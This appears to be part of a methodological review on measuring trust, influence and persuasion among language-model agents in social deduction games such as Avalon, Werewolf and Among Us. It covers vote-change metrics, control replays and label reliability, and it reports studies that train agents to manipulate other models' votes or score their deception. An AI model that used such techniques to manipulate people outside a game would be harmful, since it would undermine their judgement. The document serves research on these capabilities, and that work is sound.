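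The effects of names and seats are harder to rule out, because the players kept the same names in every game. Language models may trust some names more than others. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tested this with 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia. Players called Bob won 56.0 per cent of their games and players called Diana 53.8 per cent. This small bias is the opposite of Ellawela's result, where Diana was a favourite and Bob was not, so it poorly explains a gap of 46 per cent. Speaking order had a larger effect. The mafioso won 6 percentage points more often than average when speaking last, and the detective 7 points more often. Costa and Vicente randomised the order, whereas Ellawela's players spoke in a fixed order starting from the leader. If some seats led or spoke last more often than others, the players in them had an advantage unrelated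 to reputation.

Seats also affect the 38 per cent figure. A player that leads more often has fewer chances to be chosen by someone else, so subtracting self-inclusions from the total is not enough. The analysis should divide each player's places on other leaders' teams by the number of teams those leaders proposed.

The small number of players matters even more. With two in each group, a single favourite could produce the whole difference. If Alice had 95 of the 150 places, Diana would have 55, hardly more than the average of 51.5 for Bob and Eve. The thirty games are also not independent tests, because each game's choices feed into the memories for the next. If some players became favourites for reasons unrelated to the words in the reflections, the two with the highest scores would still have come out ahead of the bottom two about half the time.

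An early accident can have lasting effects in such a system. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose and recommend unfamiliar songs, with each agent seeing how many recommendations every song had received so far. They ran this experiment eight times for each of 13 models, plus a version in which agents could not see the counts. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who couldn't see the counts. When the program also listed the songs in order of popularity, this was true of all 13. Avalon players, unlike songs, can change how they behave. But Bob was already recommending Alice and Diana in game 3, and they may have stayed popular simply because they were popular early.

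Hashemi and colleagues' design would also suit Avalon. A researcher could run many separate tournaments, each starting with empty memories, and before each game shuffle the seats and the order of players in the prompts. Names have to stay the same within a tournament because the agents' notes refer to them. If Alice became a favourite in most tournaments, the name would be a likely cause. If different players became favourites in different tournaments and then stayed popular, the cause would be something that happened during each tournament.

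Games without memory would provide a baseline for the effects of names and seats. Ellawela ran 60 such games with five to ten players, only ten of them with five, but did not use them to test the effect of reputation. The researcher should also deal each player the same number of good roles, or compare players only when they have the same role. Keeping roles secret after each game in half the tournaments would separate the effect of a reputation for a style of play from that of a record of having been good or evil.

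Swapping the notes that players keep about each other would separate a player's reputation from its actual behaviour. The methods above can't fully do this, because agents also remember their own past play and may come to play differently. Before a game, the researcher copies the saved state and, in one copy, swaps Bob, Charlie and Diana's notes about Alice with their notes about Eve. Alice and Eve keep their own memories, names, seats and roles. The researcher then records the first team that Bob, Charlie or Diana proposes in each copy, before any discussion, and repeats this from many saved games. If leaders choose Alice 60 per cent of the time and Eve 40 per cent with the original notes, and the figures reverse after the swap, the notes caused the difference. If Alice stays at 60 per cent, the leaders are choosing Alice for some other reason.

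## Influence: comparing votes before and after a message

A player with a good record may get a place on a team without speaking. A researcher can find out whether a particular message changed anyone's mind by collecting the other players' votes before and after it. Leader approval rate can't show this, because it includes support that existed before the leader spoke.

The procedure has five steps:

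1. The players discuss as usual, and the program pauses the game just before the speaker under test.
2. Each listener privately gives a provisional vote based on everything said so far.
3. The speaker delivers the message.
4. Each listener casts a real vote.
5. The researcher counts the listeners whose provisional vote differed from the speaker's choice and whose real vote matches it.

The listener should not remember its provisional vote, because it may repeat that vote to be consistent or take the second request as a hint to change it. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this by putting its questions to a copy of each agent's conversation and continuing the game from the original. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with these questions and 89 of 120 without them. The difference could easily be chance, but these results don't rule out an effect as large as 15 percentage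 points.

### The formulas for Ratio and Decision Change

Du and Zhang measured the Sheriff's influence in Werewolf by comparing votes before and after a message. Their Ratio score compares the other players' trust in the Sheriff with their trust in one another, and their Decision Change score counts switched votes.

Ratio uses the agents' reliability ratings of one another, taken just before voting. An agent's confidence in its guess at a player's role runs from 5 for a pure guess to 10 for certainty. If a village-side agent guesses that a player is a Werewolf, that player's reliability rating is 11 minus the confidence, so a player it is certain about gets 1. In all other cases the rating equals the confidence. Let *s* be the average rating that the other players give the Sheriff on a given day, and *p* the average rating they give one another. Over *T* days,

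Ratio = (1/*T*) × Σ (*s*ₜ / *p*ₜ)

If the others rate the Sheriff at 7 and one another at 6, that day's ratio is 1.17. A score above 1 is supposed to mean that the group trusts the Sheriff more than it trusts an ordinary player.

However, an equally trusted Sheriff would not score exactly 1, because a Werewolf's ratings reflect how sure it is of its guesses, and it knows who its partner is. Suppose seven players are alive, the Werewolves rate each other 10, and every other rating is 6. A Villager who is Sheriff then scores 0.96, because the Werewolves' ratings of each other raise the average for the rest of the group. A Werewolf who is Sheriff scores 1.11, because its partner rates it 10. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar ratings but treats only those from village-side players as trust, which removes the problem.

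For Decision Change, let *n* be the number of living players other than the Sheriff. Let *k* be the number of them whose provisional vote differed from the Sheriff's vote and whose real vote was the same as the Sheriff's. Then

Decision Change = (1/*T*) × Σ (*k*ₜ / *n*ₜ)

If one of six listeners switches to the Sheriff's choice, the score for that day is 0.17.

The formula uses the Sheriff's vote, which can differ from its advice. In one game that Du and Zhang reproduce, the Sheriff tells the group to pay close attention to players 3, 6 and 7, then votes for player 3. A listener who switched its vote to player 6 after hearing this would have followed the advice, but the formula would not count it. It would be better to have the speaker record a single target in a separate field before it speaks, and to compare the votes with that target.

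Abstentions can also be miscounted as influence. In a second published game, the Sheriff and three other players all abstain on the first day. As written, the formula would count a listener who switched from a suspect to abstaining as having followed the Sheriff. The program also records any unreadable vote as an abstention, so a failure to read both the Sheriff's vote and a listener's could look like influence. Researchers can avoid both errors by excluding votes where the Sheriff abstained and reporting how many they excluded.

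### What the models scored

Du and Zhang had eight models each play the Sheriff in 30 seven-player games. Zhipu AI's GLM-3 played the other six roles in every game, so each Sheriff faced the same kind of listener. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

| Model playing the Sheriff | Ratio | Decision Change | Listeners who changed their vote in any way |
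|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.863 | 0.088 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.820 | 0.151 | 55% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.922 | 0.118 | 55% |
| InternLM-20B | 0.884 | 0.068 | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 0.882 | 0.037 | 51% |
| GLM-3 | 1.054 | 0.126 | 55% |
| GLM-4 | 1.167 | 0.113 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 1.093 | 0.107 | 46% |

Only the three largest models had a Ratio above 1, and none persuaded more than about 15 per cent of listeners to switch to its own vote. Du and Zhang concluded that few models had any real capacity for opinion leadership.

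The last column makes these modest scores hard to interpret. About half the listeners changed their vote after the Sheriff spoke, but most of them moved to something other than the Sheriff's choice. Du and Zhang suggest that the speech gave listeners additional information. The listeners' votes may also have been unstable. Suppose six players are alive and each listener can vote for any of the other five or abstain. If half of the listeners abandon their provisional vote and pick at random among the five remaining options, a listener who disagreed with the Sheriff has a one in ten chance of ending up in agreement. If nearly everyone disagreed at first, random switching alone would produce a Decision Change of almost 0.10, close to what most of the models scored.

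The way games ended also affected the scores. Because only the Sheriff ran on the model under test, the program stopped the game as soon as the Sheriff was out. It discarded games in which the Werewolves killed the Sheriff on the first night. Mistral-7B survived to the end in 20 per cent of its games and InternLM-20B in 57 per cent, so their scores cover different stretches of play. Yi-34B could read only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time and sometimes failed to answer as the game record grew. When a Sheriff produced no usable speech, the other players saw only that it had said nothing, so Yi-34B's very low Decision Change may reflect missing speeches as well as weak ones.

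### Trusted but not followed

Mistral-7B had the lowest Ratio of the eight models and the highest Decision Change. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two scores is only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without Mistral-7B it is 0.61, so one model accounts for much of the disagreement, but there are good reasons for the two scores to differ.

A trusted Sheriff may have few votes left to change. If five of six listeners already plan to vote for the player the Sheriff chooses, Decision Change can't exceed 0.17 that day. A distrusted Sheriff can still win votes by offering a convincing reason, or by naming a suspect when nobody else has one. Ratio and Decision Change can also move in opposite directions for the same model. When Du and Zhang gave Baichuan2-13B extra training on questions about the rules, its Ratio rose from 0.922 to 1.002 and its Decision Change fell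 from 0.118 to 0.076.

Human listeners showed a similar gap between trust and influence. Eight students who knew Werewolf each played five games with six GLM-3 agents, typing their messages and moves. They trusted the Sheriff considerably more than the other agents (a Ratio of 1.341, compared with 1.054 when GLM-3 agents judged a GLM-3 Sheriff) but rarely adopted its choice (a Decision Change of 0.083, compared with 0.126). In interviews, they said the agents kept urging others to provide more information instead of analysing the game, which gives a listener little to follow.

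The human figures rest on little data, because each game had only one human listener. If the students averaged two votes per game, a Decision Change of 0.083 would amount to about seven switches in 80 votes. The agents in these games also elected their Sheriff, unlike those in the main simulations. Du and Zhang found a correlation of 0.233 between the students' reliability ratings and the agents', and took this as partial support for using agents' ratings. The correlation is weak, so a Sheriff's Ratio among agents is a poor guide to how people would rate the same Sheriff.

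In a smaller trial, students played the Sheriff in about 20 rounds with language-model listeners. They scored a Ratio of 1.231 and a Decision Change of 0.226, which was about 50% higher than the best model's. This suggests that a better speaker could sway the listeners more than the models did, although the sample was too small and narrow to set a human standard.

### How much of the score belongs to the title

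In the main simulations, the moderator appointed the Sheriff but falsely told the players that they had chosen it "after discussion and a vote". Any influence the Sheriff had therefore came partly from its title and the claim that it had been elected. This claim could also work against the Sheriff. In one published game, the first agent to speak casts suspicion on the Sheriff because Werewolf allies might have influenced the vote.

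Du and Zhang compared the Ratio of players in each role with and without the office of Sheriff, in games where all seven players ran on the same model. Players scored higher as Sheriff in seven of eight comparisons. A GLM-3 Werewolf scored 0.903 as an ordinary player and 0.996 as Sheriff, and a GLM-4 Guard went from 0.969 to 1.067. The exception was a GLM-4 Villager, which fell from 1.043 to 1.015. Since being Sheriff could add nearly 0.10, GPT-4's main result of 1.093 is not strong evidence that it earned extra trust by what it said.

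Du and Zhang also tested whether a real election would change the results. GLM-3 agents elected a Sheriff, and the program then replaced the winner with the model under test. With the election, ChatGLM3-6B's Ratio was 0.876 instead of 0.863 and InternLM-20B's was 0.879 instead of 0.884, while their Decision Change scores moved by about 0.015 in opposite directions. Du and Zhang concluded that skipping the election made very little difference. But in both versions the players heard that there had been an election, so the comparison can't measure the effect of that announcement.

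The Sheriff also speaks last, and Costa and Vicente's results for Mafia suggest that speaking order matters. A researcher can separate the effect of the title from the effect of speaking order by replaying the same speech to the same listeners, so that the quality of the speech can't explain any difference. In the first replay the speaker is Sheriff and speaks last, in the second it speaks last without the title, and in the third it has no title and speaks in the middle. Comparing the first two replays measures the effect of the title, and comparing the last two measures the effect of speaking last rather than in the middle.

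### Three corrections to a count of switched votes

Suppose 100 of 160 listeners disagree with the speaker's choice before the message and 60 agree. The researcher collects their second votes after the message and also runs a control replay, in which the program returns to the same saved point and collects second votes without delivering the message.

| | After the message | In the control replay |
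|---|---|---|
| Switch to the speaker's choice, of the 100 who disagreed | 20 | 9 |
| Switch away from the speaker's choice, of the 60 who agreed | 6 | 12 |
| Net change in votes for the speaker's choice | +14 | −3 |

The simplest score divides the 20 switches by all 160 listeners, which gives 12.5 per cent. Sixty of those listeners already agreed with the speaker, so they could not have switched. Counting only the 100 who disagreed beforehand raises the score to 20 per cent and makes it possible to compare a speaker facing a hostile group with one facing a friendly group.

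Six supporters switched away from the speaker after the message, so the speaker's net gain was 14 votes, not 20. Decision Change does not subtract these losses, so a speaker who attracts ten listeners and drives away ten others gets the same score as one who attracts ten and loses nobody.

The remaining correction is for switches that would have happened anyway. In the control replay, 9 of the 100 listeners who disagreed moved to the speaker's choice without hearing the message. Subtracting them from the 20 leaves 11 percentage points attributable to the message. This difference between two rates doesn't identify which listeners the message persuaded. The estimate is also uncertain because there are so few listeners, and if the votes were independent, the plausible range would be about 1 to 21 points.

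The control replay also shows how many existing supporters the message kept, which a count of new supporters leaves out. Without the message, 12 of the 60 supporters would have changed their votes, but only 6 did after hearing it. The message therefore kept 6 votes and won 11, a total effect of 17 votes among 160 listeners. When a speaker's side is ahead, most of the speaker's influence may come from keeping supporters.

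The control must also ask for a second vote, because being asked again can make an agent reconsider. Researchers must also decide what replaces the message in the control. If the speaker stays silent, the comparison measures the effect of saying anything, and listeners may find the silence suspicious. Having the speaker deliver a neutral sentence that names the same target isolates the effect of the argument.

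### How much votes change on a rerun

Li and colleagues used control replays to test whether how an agent phrases a message affects other players. They played 30 seven-player games of Werewolf with agents running on a DeepSeek model and saved the game state at the start of each day. They then reran each day with one player's messages reworded, taking each living player in turn, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

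Their game program lets them change a message's wording without changing its content. An agent first chooses a structured statement, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote to execute player 1, and then expresses it in a sentence. The researchers rewrote only the sentence. One experiment used simpler language, a neutral paraphrase and more elaborate language. Another used four mixtures of blunt and friendly phrasing. Automatic checks tested whether each rewritten sentence kept the original's players, roles, action and reasons, and the program used the original wording after two failed attempts.

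Each experiment also included two control replays, with no rewriting, for every combination of player and day. The language experiment took 1,445 replays and the politeness experiment 2,890, or 4,335 in total. All replays of a day shared the same saved answers up to the chosen player's first speech, after which the model generated new ones.

In the controls for the language experiment, 14.2 per cent of other players' votes and 9.3 per cent of choices made at night differed from those in the original game, although the wording was the same. Trust ratings moved by an average of 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. In the controls for the politeness experiment, 16.0 per cent of votes changed. The model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

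With simpler language, about 16 per cent of votes changed, 2.1 percentage points more than in the control. Without the control, a researcher might have concluded that simpler language changed one vote in six. Nearly all of those changes were ordinary variation between runs, and the 2.1-point difference was within the margin of error.

Wording had no detectable effect on trust. Average changes in the ratings were within 0.03 points of the control, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out any practically important penalty for simple language. The result for votes is slightly less certain. Simpler and more elaborate language each changed votes about 4 percentage points more often than the neutral paraphrase, which would look significant on its own. But Li and colleagues made 15 comparisons in that experiment, and some were likely to look significant by chance. After correction for this,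 no effect on votes or night choices remained significant.

Two researchers and two language models correctly ranked the simple and elaborate versions in every pair they compared, so the lack of an effect was not due to rewrites that were too subtle to notice. But the result applies only to style, and only to one model playing one version of Werewolf. An agent unaffected by phrasing may still respond to a new accusation or a better reason.

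The 14.2 per cent can't be subtracted from a Decision Change score. Li and colleagues reran everything from one player's first speech onward and counted any vote that differed from the original. Other players' speeches could change too, so small differences had time to grow. Decision Change compares votes before and after a single speech and counts only switches to the Sheriff's choice. The two studies also used different models as listeners. Subtracting 14.2 points from GLM-4's score of 11.3 would give a negative number, which makes no sense as a measure of its influence. Each study needs its own control, with the same listeners, question and definition of a switch.

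Even within one game, the control should be taken at the moment being studied. Karpov and colleagues asked agents for their top suspect five times at each of nine saved points. Pairs of answers from the same point disagreed in 30 of 40 cases during introductions, 12 of 20 at night and none of 20 at voting. Only two of the saved points were votes, too few to establish that votes are generally stable, but a noise estimate from the start of a game could be badly wrong for the end.

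Replaying a game once per message is also not enough to measure the message's effect. In another experiment, Karpov and colleagues returned to 11 voting decisions and continued the game from each one with 20 different statements from the voter, including the original. The village won 26 of the 220 continuations. After one player's decision, 3 of the 20 statements led to a village win, while the original led to a loss. This doesn't show that those three were better arguments, because each statement had only one continuation and many of the statements changed the speaker's vote as well as its words. Karpov and colleagues say that estimating an effect would require repeated controls.

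### Training agents to change votes

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to influence other players. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded messages according to how the other players voted. The other players ran on fixed models. One task is the paired vote on Avalon teams described earlier, and its main score is how often the group makes the final decision the agent wants.

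Their other task uses One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game with one night and one vote. The agent plays the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the werewolf side wins. During the discussion, it chooses an innocent player as its target and tries to get the others to vote for that player. The score is the share of the other players' votes that go to the target.

The table gives the increase in each score from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. Zhang and colleagues write these increases as percentages but apparently mean percentage points.

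| Model in training | Getting the desired decision on an Avalon team | Drawing votes to the Minion's target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 18.1 | 5.8 |

Every model improved at both tasks, but the size of the gain is a poor basis for ranking them. Four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on the Minion task produced gains of 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

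The Avalon result is the stronger evidence of influence because it includes a vote before the message. The main score alone would not be enough, since a group decision can go the agent's way without its help. But the share of other players voting the agent's way also rose after its message. This change, called the follow shift, already subtracts switches away from the agent's side. The study does not describe a control replay without the message, but measuring improvement over training partly makes up for this. Random switching should affect early and late scores about equally, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

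The Minion task has no vote before the discussion, so a higher score may not mean that the Minion persuaded anyone. Zhang and colleagues let the Minion choose its own target because a target set by the program might be implausible. The Minion could therefore raise its score by learning to predict whom the others already suspect. The share of votes that avoided the Werewolf also rose, by 36.5 for DeepSeek-7B and by between 3.3 and 12.2 for the others. That rise is harder to explain by the choice of target, since the Minion can't choose who the Werewolf is. A provisional vote before the Minion's first speech would show how many players already meant to vote for its target.

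Longer messages are another possible explanation for the gains. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer messages in all four repeated runs of the Minion task, and Qwen2.5-14B's messages also grew. Listeners may have responded more to the amount of text, or to how often it repeated a name, than to its reasoning. Length can't explain every gain, because DeepSeek-7B improved at the Avalon task while writing less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't separate the effect of evidence from the effects of clarity, repetition, confidence or exploiting a particular model's weaknesses.

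A length-matched control would address part of this question. The program could replace the trained agent's message with one that has the same number of words and names the same target but gives no reason. If the original wins 20 per cent of opposing listeners and the replacement wins 18 per cent, the argument adds only 2 percentage points. Capping message length during training would instead test whether a model can become more influential without writing more.

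### Smaller shifts than a switched vote

A listener's vote changes only when they pass some threshold, so several messages may build support before anyone switches. Foaster, which publishes a Werewolf benchmark for language models, tracks this in some of its games by asking players how they intend to vote before and after each daytime message. In one example, villagers rate from 0 to 100 per cent how willing they are to eliminate Nina, a werewolf whom the village votes out at the end of the day.

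The example also shows why the speaker must not count as one of its own listeners. When Bob announced that he would vote for Nina, his own rating rose from 65 to 85 per cent, while Hugo's rose from 73 to 85 and Liam's from 70 to 80. After an earlier message from Liam, his own rating shifted by 15 points, Bob's by 6 and Hugo's by 4. The speaker's rating shifted most both times, perhaps because making an accusation strengthens the accuser's belief, or because the speaker had already made up its mind. Influence should therefore be measured from the other players' smaller shifts, and even these need a control, because ratings on a 100-point scale can vary from one request to the next.

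Foaster also publishes a "manipulation success" score, the share of days on which the village eliminates one of its own while the model under test plays the werewolves. This measures outcomes, not changed votes. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 93 per cent on the first day, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 60 per cent. The game begins with four villagers and two werewolves. If the werewolves kill a villager on the first night, three of the remaining five players are villagers, so a random elimination would remove a villager 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore did no better than chance, while GPT-5 did far better.

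Researchers can also score a message without collecting votes. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) have the speaker's model write three desirable replies from the next player and three undesirable ones. They then calculate how much more probable the desirable replies are after a given message. The score can differ between two messages even when neither would change a vote. However, the probabilities come from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model used in place of the real listener, whose probabilities the researchers could not obtain. A high score is therefore a prediction of influence, and testing it would require delivering the message to the actual listeners and counting their votes.

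## Labelling messages as trusting, distrusting or persuasive

To study how players treat one another in discussion, which votes don't show, Lan and colleagues had ChatGPT label the agents' responses in their Avalon study as expressing trust (teamwork), distrust (confrontation) or ambivalence towards other players. They then calculated the share of each attitude for every pairing of speaker's role and target's role, such as how often Merlin expressed distrust of Morgana.

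### Who trusted whom in Avalon

Merlin, who knows both evil players, confronted them often. Percival, who can't tell Merlin and Morgana apart, confronted both. Loyal Servants, who start with no information about the other players, tended to avoid confrontation. The baseline agents' attitudes varied little from role to role. Lan and colleagues concluded that their own agents adapted to their roles much as human players do.

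The attitudes fit what each role knows, but they aren't necessarily good play. Merlin's accusations help the good side pick teams, but they also help the Assassin work out who Merlin is. Percival confronts both of its candidates for Merlin, so it treats its best-informed ally as an enemy. The results also come from few games, and each set of ten games has only 30 to 50 rounds of Percival's talk.

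As a game went on, players expressed more trust in allies and less in enemies, although Loyal Servants found this harder and kept trusting some enemies.

Learning between games made a larger difference. Without it, evil players confronted others often, while good players confronted less and treated all targets much the same. After learning, evil players expressed more trust, and good players aimed more of their distrust at likely enemies and less at likely allies. The good players' change looks like better judgement. The evil players' higher "teamwork" score probably means they hid their role better, since an evil player who attacks everyone soon attracts suspicion.

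Lan and colleagues don't report checking these labels against human readers or print the labelling prompt, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT mislabelled a message or how it handled borderline ones. The three categories also include no obvious label for a player whom the speaker never mentions. If ChatGPT treated silence as ambivalence, a quiet Loyal Servant would appear undecided about everyone.

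### What a public label can show

Suppose Morgana says, "Player 4 has backed sensible teams and deserves a place on this quest," and player 4 is a Loyal Servant. The correct label is trust, because the message expresses trust. Lan and colleagues' method would count the message as teamwork.

The label doesn't show what Morgana privately believes or how the message affects player 4. Morgana does think player 4 is good, since it knows that everyone except itself and the Assassin is. But the praise is insincere as an offer of cooperation if Morgana only wants player 4's vote on a later team. Player 4 may return the compliment or find it suspicious.

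Players' later actions can show whether they do what they say. A study by He and colleagues checked this in two voting games, Survivor and Dead Last. After a player called on the others to vote someone out, its own next vote followed the call 83 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance. When weak models broke their own calls, they voted for players nobody had named, while strong models sensibly switched to another player's call once their own had lost support. The researchers also had a Qwen model label declarations of alliance. GPT-5-mini kept 92 per cent of its declarations about voting together, and Gemma3-4B kept 59 per cent. So even when an expression of trust from Gemma3-4B is labelled correctly, it is weaker evidence of what the model will do next than one from GPT-5-mini.

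### Distrust and hostility

In Avalon, a player on the good side is supposed to distrust its actual enemies, so frequent confrontation need not mean that a group is in trouble, as it may in everyday life. A researcher should therefore split the distrust labels by the target's true side.

Suppose one Loyal Servant expresses distrust in half of its statements about other players, whether they are good or evil. Another does so in half of its statements about evil players but only a tenth of those about good ones. If each talks equally often about each of the five other players, the first has a confrontation score of 50 per cent and the second 26 per cent. The second Servant is the better player but looks less confrontational, although both confront enemies equally often. The gap between distrust of enemies and distrust of allies is more informative. It is zero for the first Servant and 40 percentage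 points for the second. A Percival that distrusted Merlin and Morgana equally would also show no gap between those two.

For evil speakers, the same split separates false accusations against good players from attacks on a partner, which are probably attempts to look innocent.

Hostility is a matter of tone, so it needs a separate label from distrust. "Both failed quests included player 5, so I'd leave them out" and "Player 5 is a pathetic liar" both express distrust, but only the second is hostile. An agent that politely names the right suspects should score high on distrust of enemies and low on hostility.

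### How to label messages

Each label should cover one speaker's attitude to one other player in one message. "I trust player 2 but not player 5" is then labelled "trusting" for player 2, "distrusting" for player 5 and "not mentioned" for everyone else. The judge also needs some of the preceding conversation, because a message like "I agree with her" is unclear without it. In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained small language models to label persuasion tactics in human games. The models performed better when they were also given the five previous utterances, but much longer extracts could make them perform worse.

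The judge, whether a person or a model, should work from a written codebook of definitions and rulings on borderline cases. Yang and colleagues, for example, distinguish a suspicion, which raises the possibility that a player is a wolf, from an accusation, which states it as fact. A codebook for trust in Avalon might include the following rulings.

| Message | Label for player 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
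| "Let's leave player 5 out and test player 2." | Ambivalent | Leaving someone out is not in itself distrust |
| "Player 3 thinks player 5 is evil." | Ambivalent | The speaker reports a view without adopting it |
| "I'd take player 5, but I'm watching them." | Trust | The speaker would still put player 5 on the team |
| "If player 2 is good, player 5 is lying." | Ambivalent | The speaker has not said whether player 2 is good |

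Other rulings would be reasonable. The important thing is to settle them before labelling begins and publish them with the results.

The judge should not know the speaker's role. A judge who knows that Morgana is speaking may label its praise as manipulation and identical praise from a Loyal Servant as trust. The labels would then reflect the judge's expectations about each role. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, removed role labels and model names before three people rated messages from Chinese Werewolf games. Researchers also have to remove private reasoning, which often states the role. Once the labels are final, the program can add each speaker's and target's role.

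The model used as a judge should preferably not be one of the models under test, because it may judge its own style more generously. Lan and colleagues, for example, used ChatGPT both to play and to judge.

At least two people should then independently label the same sample of messages. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) shows one way to handle disagreements. Models sent messages about the move they would make, and a human rater and GPT-4o mini each labelled 12,960 of these messages by the move announced. They disagreed on 846. A second person read those and agreed with the first on 611, and the researchers used the majority label. This is efficient, but it can't catch messages that the first person and GPT-4o mini both gave the same wrong label. Checking a random sample of the messages they agreed on would give an estimate of those errors.

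### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will often agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 70 per cent of messages as trust, 20 per cent as distrust and 10 per cent as ambivalent, and they agree on 80 per cent. Raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which means the raters achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

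The table shows one way the labels for 100 messages could produce this result.

| | Second rater: trust | Second rater: distrust | Second rater: ambivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: trust | 62 | 5 | 3 |
| First rater: distrust | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| First rater: ambivalent | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The two raters agreed on only 13 of the 27 messages that either of them labelled as distrust. A confrontation score based on these labels would be much less reliable than the 80 per cent agreement suggests, so a study should report agreement for each label as well as overall. For the same reason, the 96 per cent agreement (144 of 150 messages) between Yang and colleagues' model judge and human readers is not comparable with a kappa.

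Very uneven labels can also be a sign of a problem with the judge. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games modelled on Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks and hold meetings to vote out hidden impostors who are killing them. Google's Gemini sorted the agents' 34,882 utterances by purpose and labelled 98 per cent as directives, meaning attempts to get someone to do something. Two people who labelled a random sample of 50 utterances agreed on only 72 per cent. Wherever they disagreed, at least one of them chose a label other than directive, so at least one person must have done so for 14 per cent or more of the sample, compared with Gemini's 2 per cent across all utterances. The high share of directives may therefore be due as much to how Gemini labelled the utterances as to what the agents said.

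Gemini's labels also varied when the researchers repeated the task, with only 40.9 per cent of utterances receiving the same label in all three runs. In nearly all the rest, two runs agreed and one differed, so a single run differed from the majority about a fifth of the time. Gemini was more consistent when sorting utterances by type of deception, giving 87.2 per cent the same label in every run, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

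Many researchers measure agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters. By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people who labelled deception in a multi-agent game reached an alpha of 0.71, measured on only 24 of the study's 392 runs.

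Agreement between human coders is also a useful benchmark for a model judge. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a model judge agreed with human coders slightly less than they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.79) when coding agents' verbal and non-verbal behaviour. If human coders reach only 0.4 with one another, the codebook needs work before anyone tests a model.

Raters agree less when labels require more interpretation. GPT-4o mini and the human rater reached a kappa of 0.90 on which move a message announced, a label that stays close to the message's literal content. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three model judges rated agents in a simulated New York. Their pairwise kappas were 0.62 to 0.76 for how goal-directed an agent was, but 0.13 to 0.30 for how susceptible it was to manipulation. The researchers did not base strong claims on these scores. Judging whether a message expresses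 trust probably takes more interpretation than identifying an announced move and less than rating susceptibility to manipulation, so researchers can't assume that their judge is reliable without testing it.

A judge with a good overall kappa can still make more errors on some roles than on others. Suppose Merlin and the Loyal Servants both express distrust in 30 per cent of their messages, but Merlin is blunt and the Servants hint. A judge that detects 90 per cent of blunt remarks and 60 per cent of hints will label 27 per cent of Merlin's messages as distrusting, but only 18 per cent of the Servants'. The human-labelled sample therefore needs enough messages from each role to estimate the judge's error rate for that role.

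### Counting persuasion tactics

Labels can also describe how a speaker tries to persuade. Lai and colleagues compiled 199 games played by people, mostly One Night Ultimate Werewolf, from research recordings and YouTube. Three annotators labelled 26,647 utterances for six persuasion tactics. An utterance could have several labels or none.

| Tactic | What the speaker does | Alpha, research recordings | Alpha, YouTube |
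|---|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration | States their own role | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accusation | Claims that someone has a certain role or strategy | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Interrogation | Asks about someone's role or behaviour | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Call for action | Urges others to do something in the game | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Defence | Defends a person or an argument | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Evidence | Gives facts or information about the game | 0.75 | 0.60 |

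The annotators practised on the same dialogues, discussed their disagreements and tried again until alpha exceeded 0.6 for every tactic. The table gives the agreement in the final practice round. The annotators then labelled the remaining dialogues independently, so the quality of those labels may differ.

In *The Werewolf Among Us*, a student project, Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025) applied the six tactics to 19 games between language models and compared these with 163 of the human games. The models relied overwhelmingly on calls for action, while people used a wider mix. However, the human games had a single round of discussion and one vote, while the models played several rounds with eliminations. Jonnalagadda and Jones also acknowledge that their labelling was less thorough. One of their sample messages is labelled "No Strategy", although the speaker claims to be a Villager, casts suspicion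 on Hayley and urges the group to vote out the werewolves.

Message length adds to the difficulty because a longer message has room for more tactics. The average human utterance with a tactic was about ten words long, while one of the sample model messages has more than 150 words and four labels. A fair comparison would split the model's messages into sentences or count tactics per 100 words.

*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) uses a larger set of 25 tactics. Eight models played 640 games based on Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor in each game. Gemini Flash 1.5 tagged the dialogue, and the players used every tactic except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. Appeals to logic and demands that others prove their innocence were among the most common. Agreement between Gemini and human annotators was only 0.56, too low to support even tentative conclusions.

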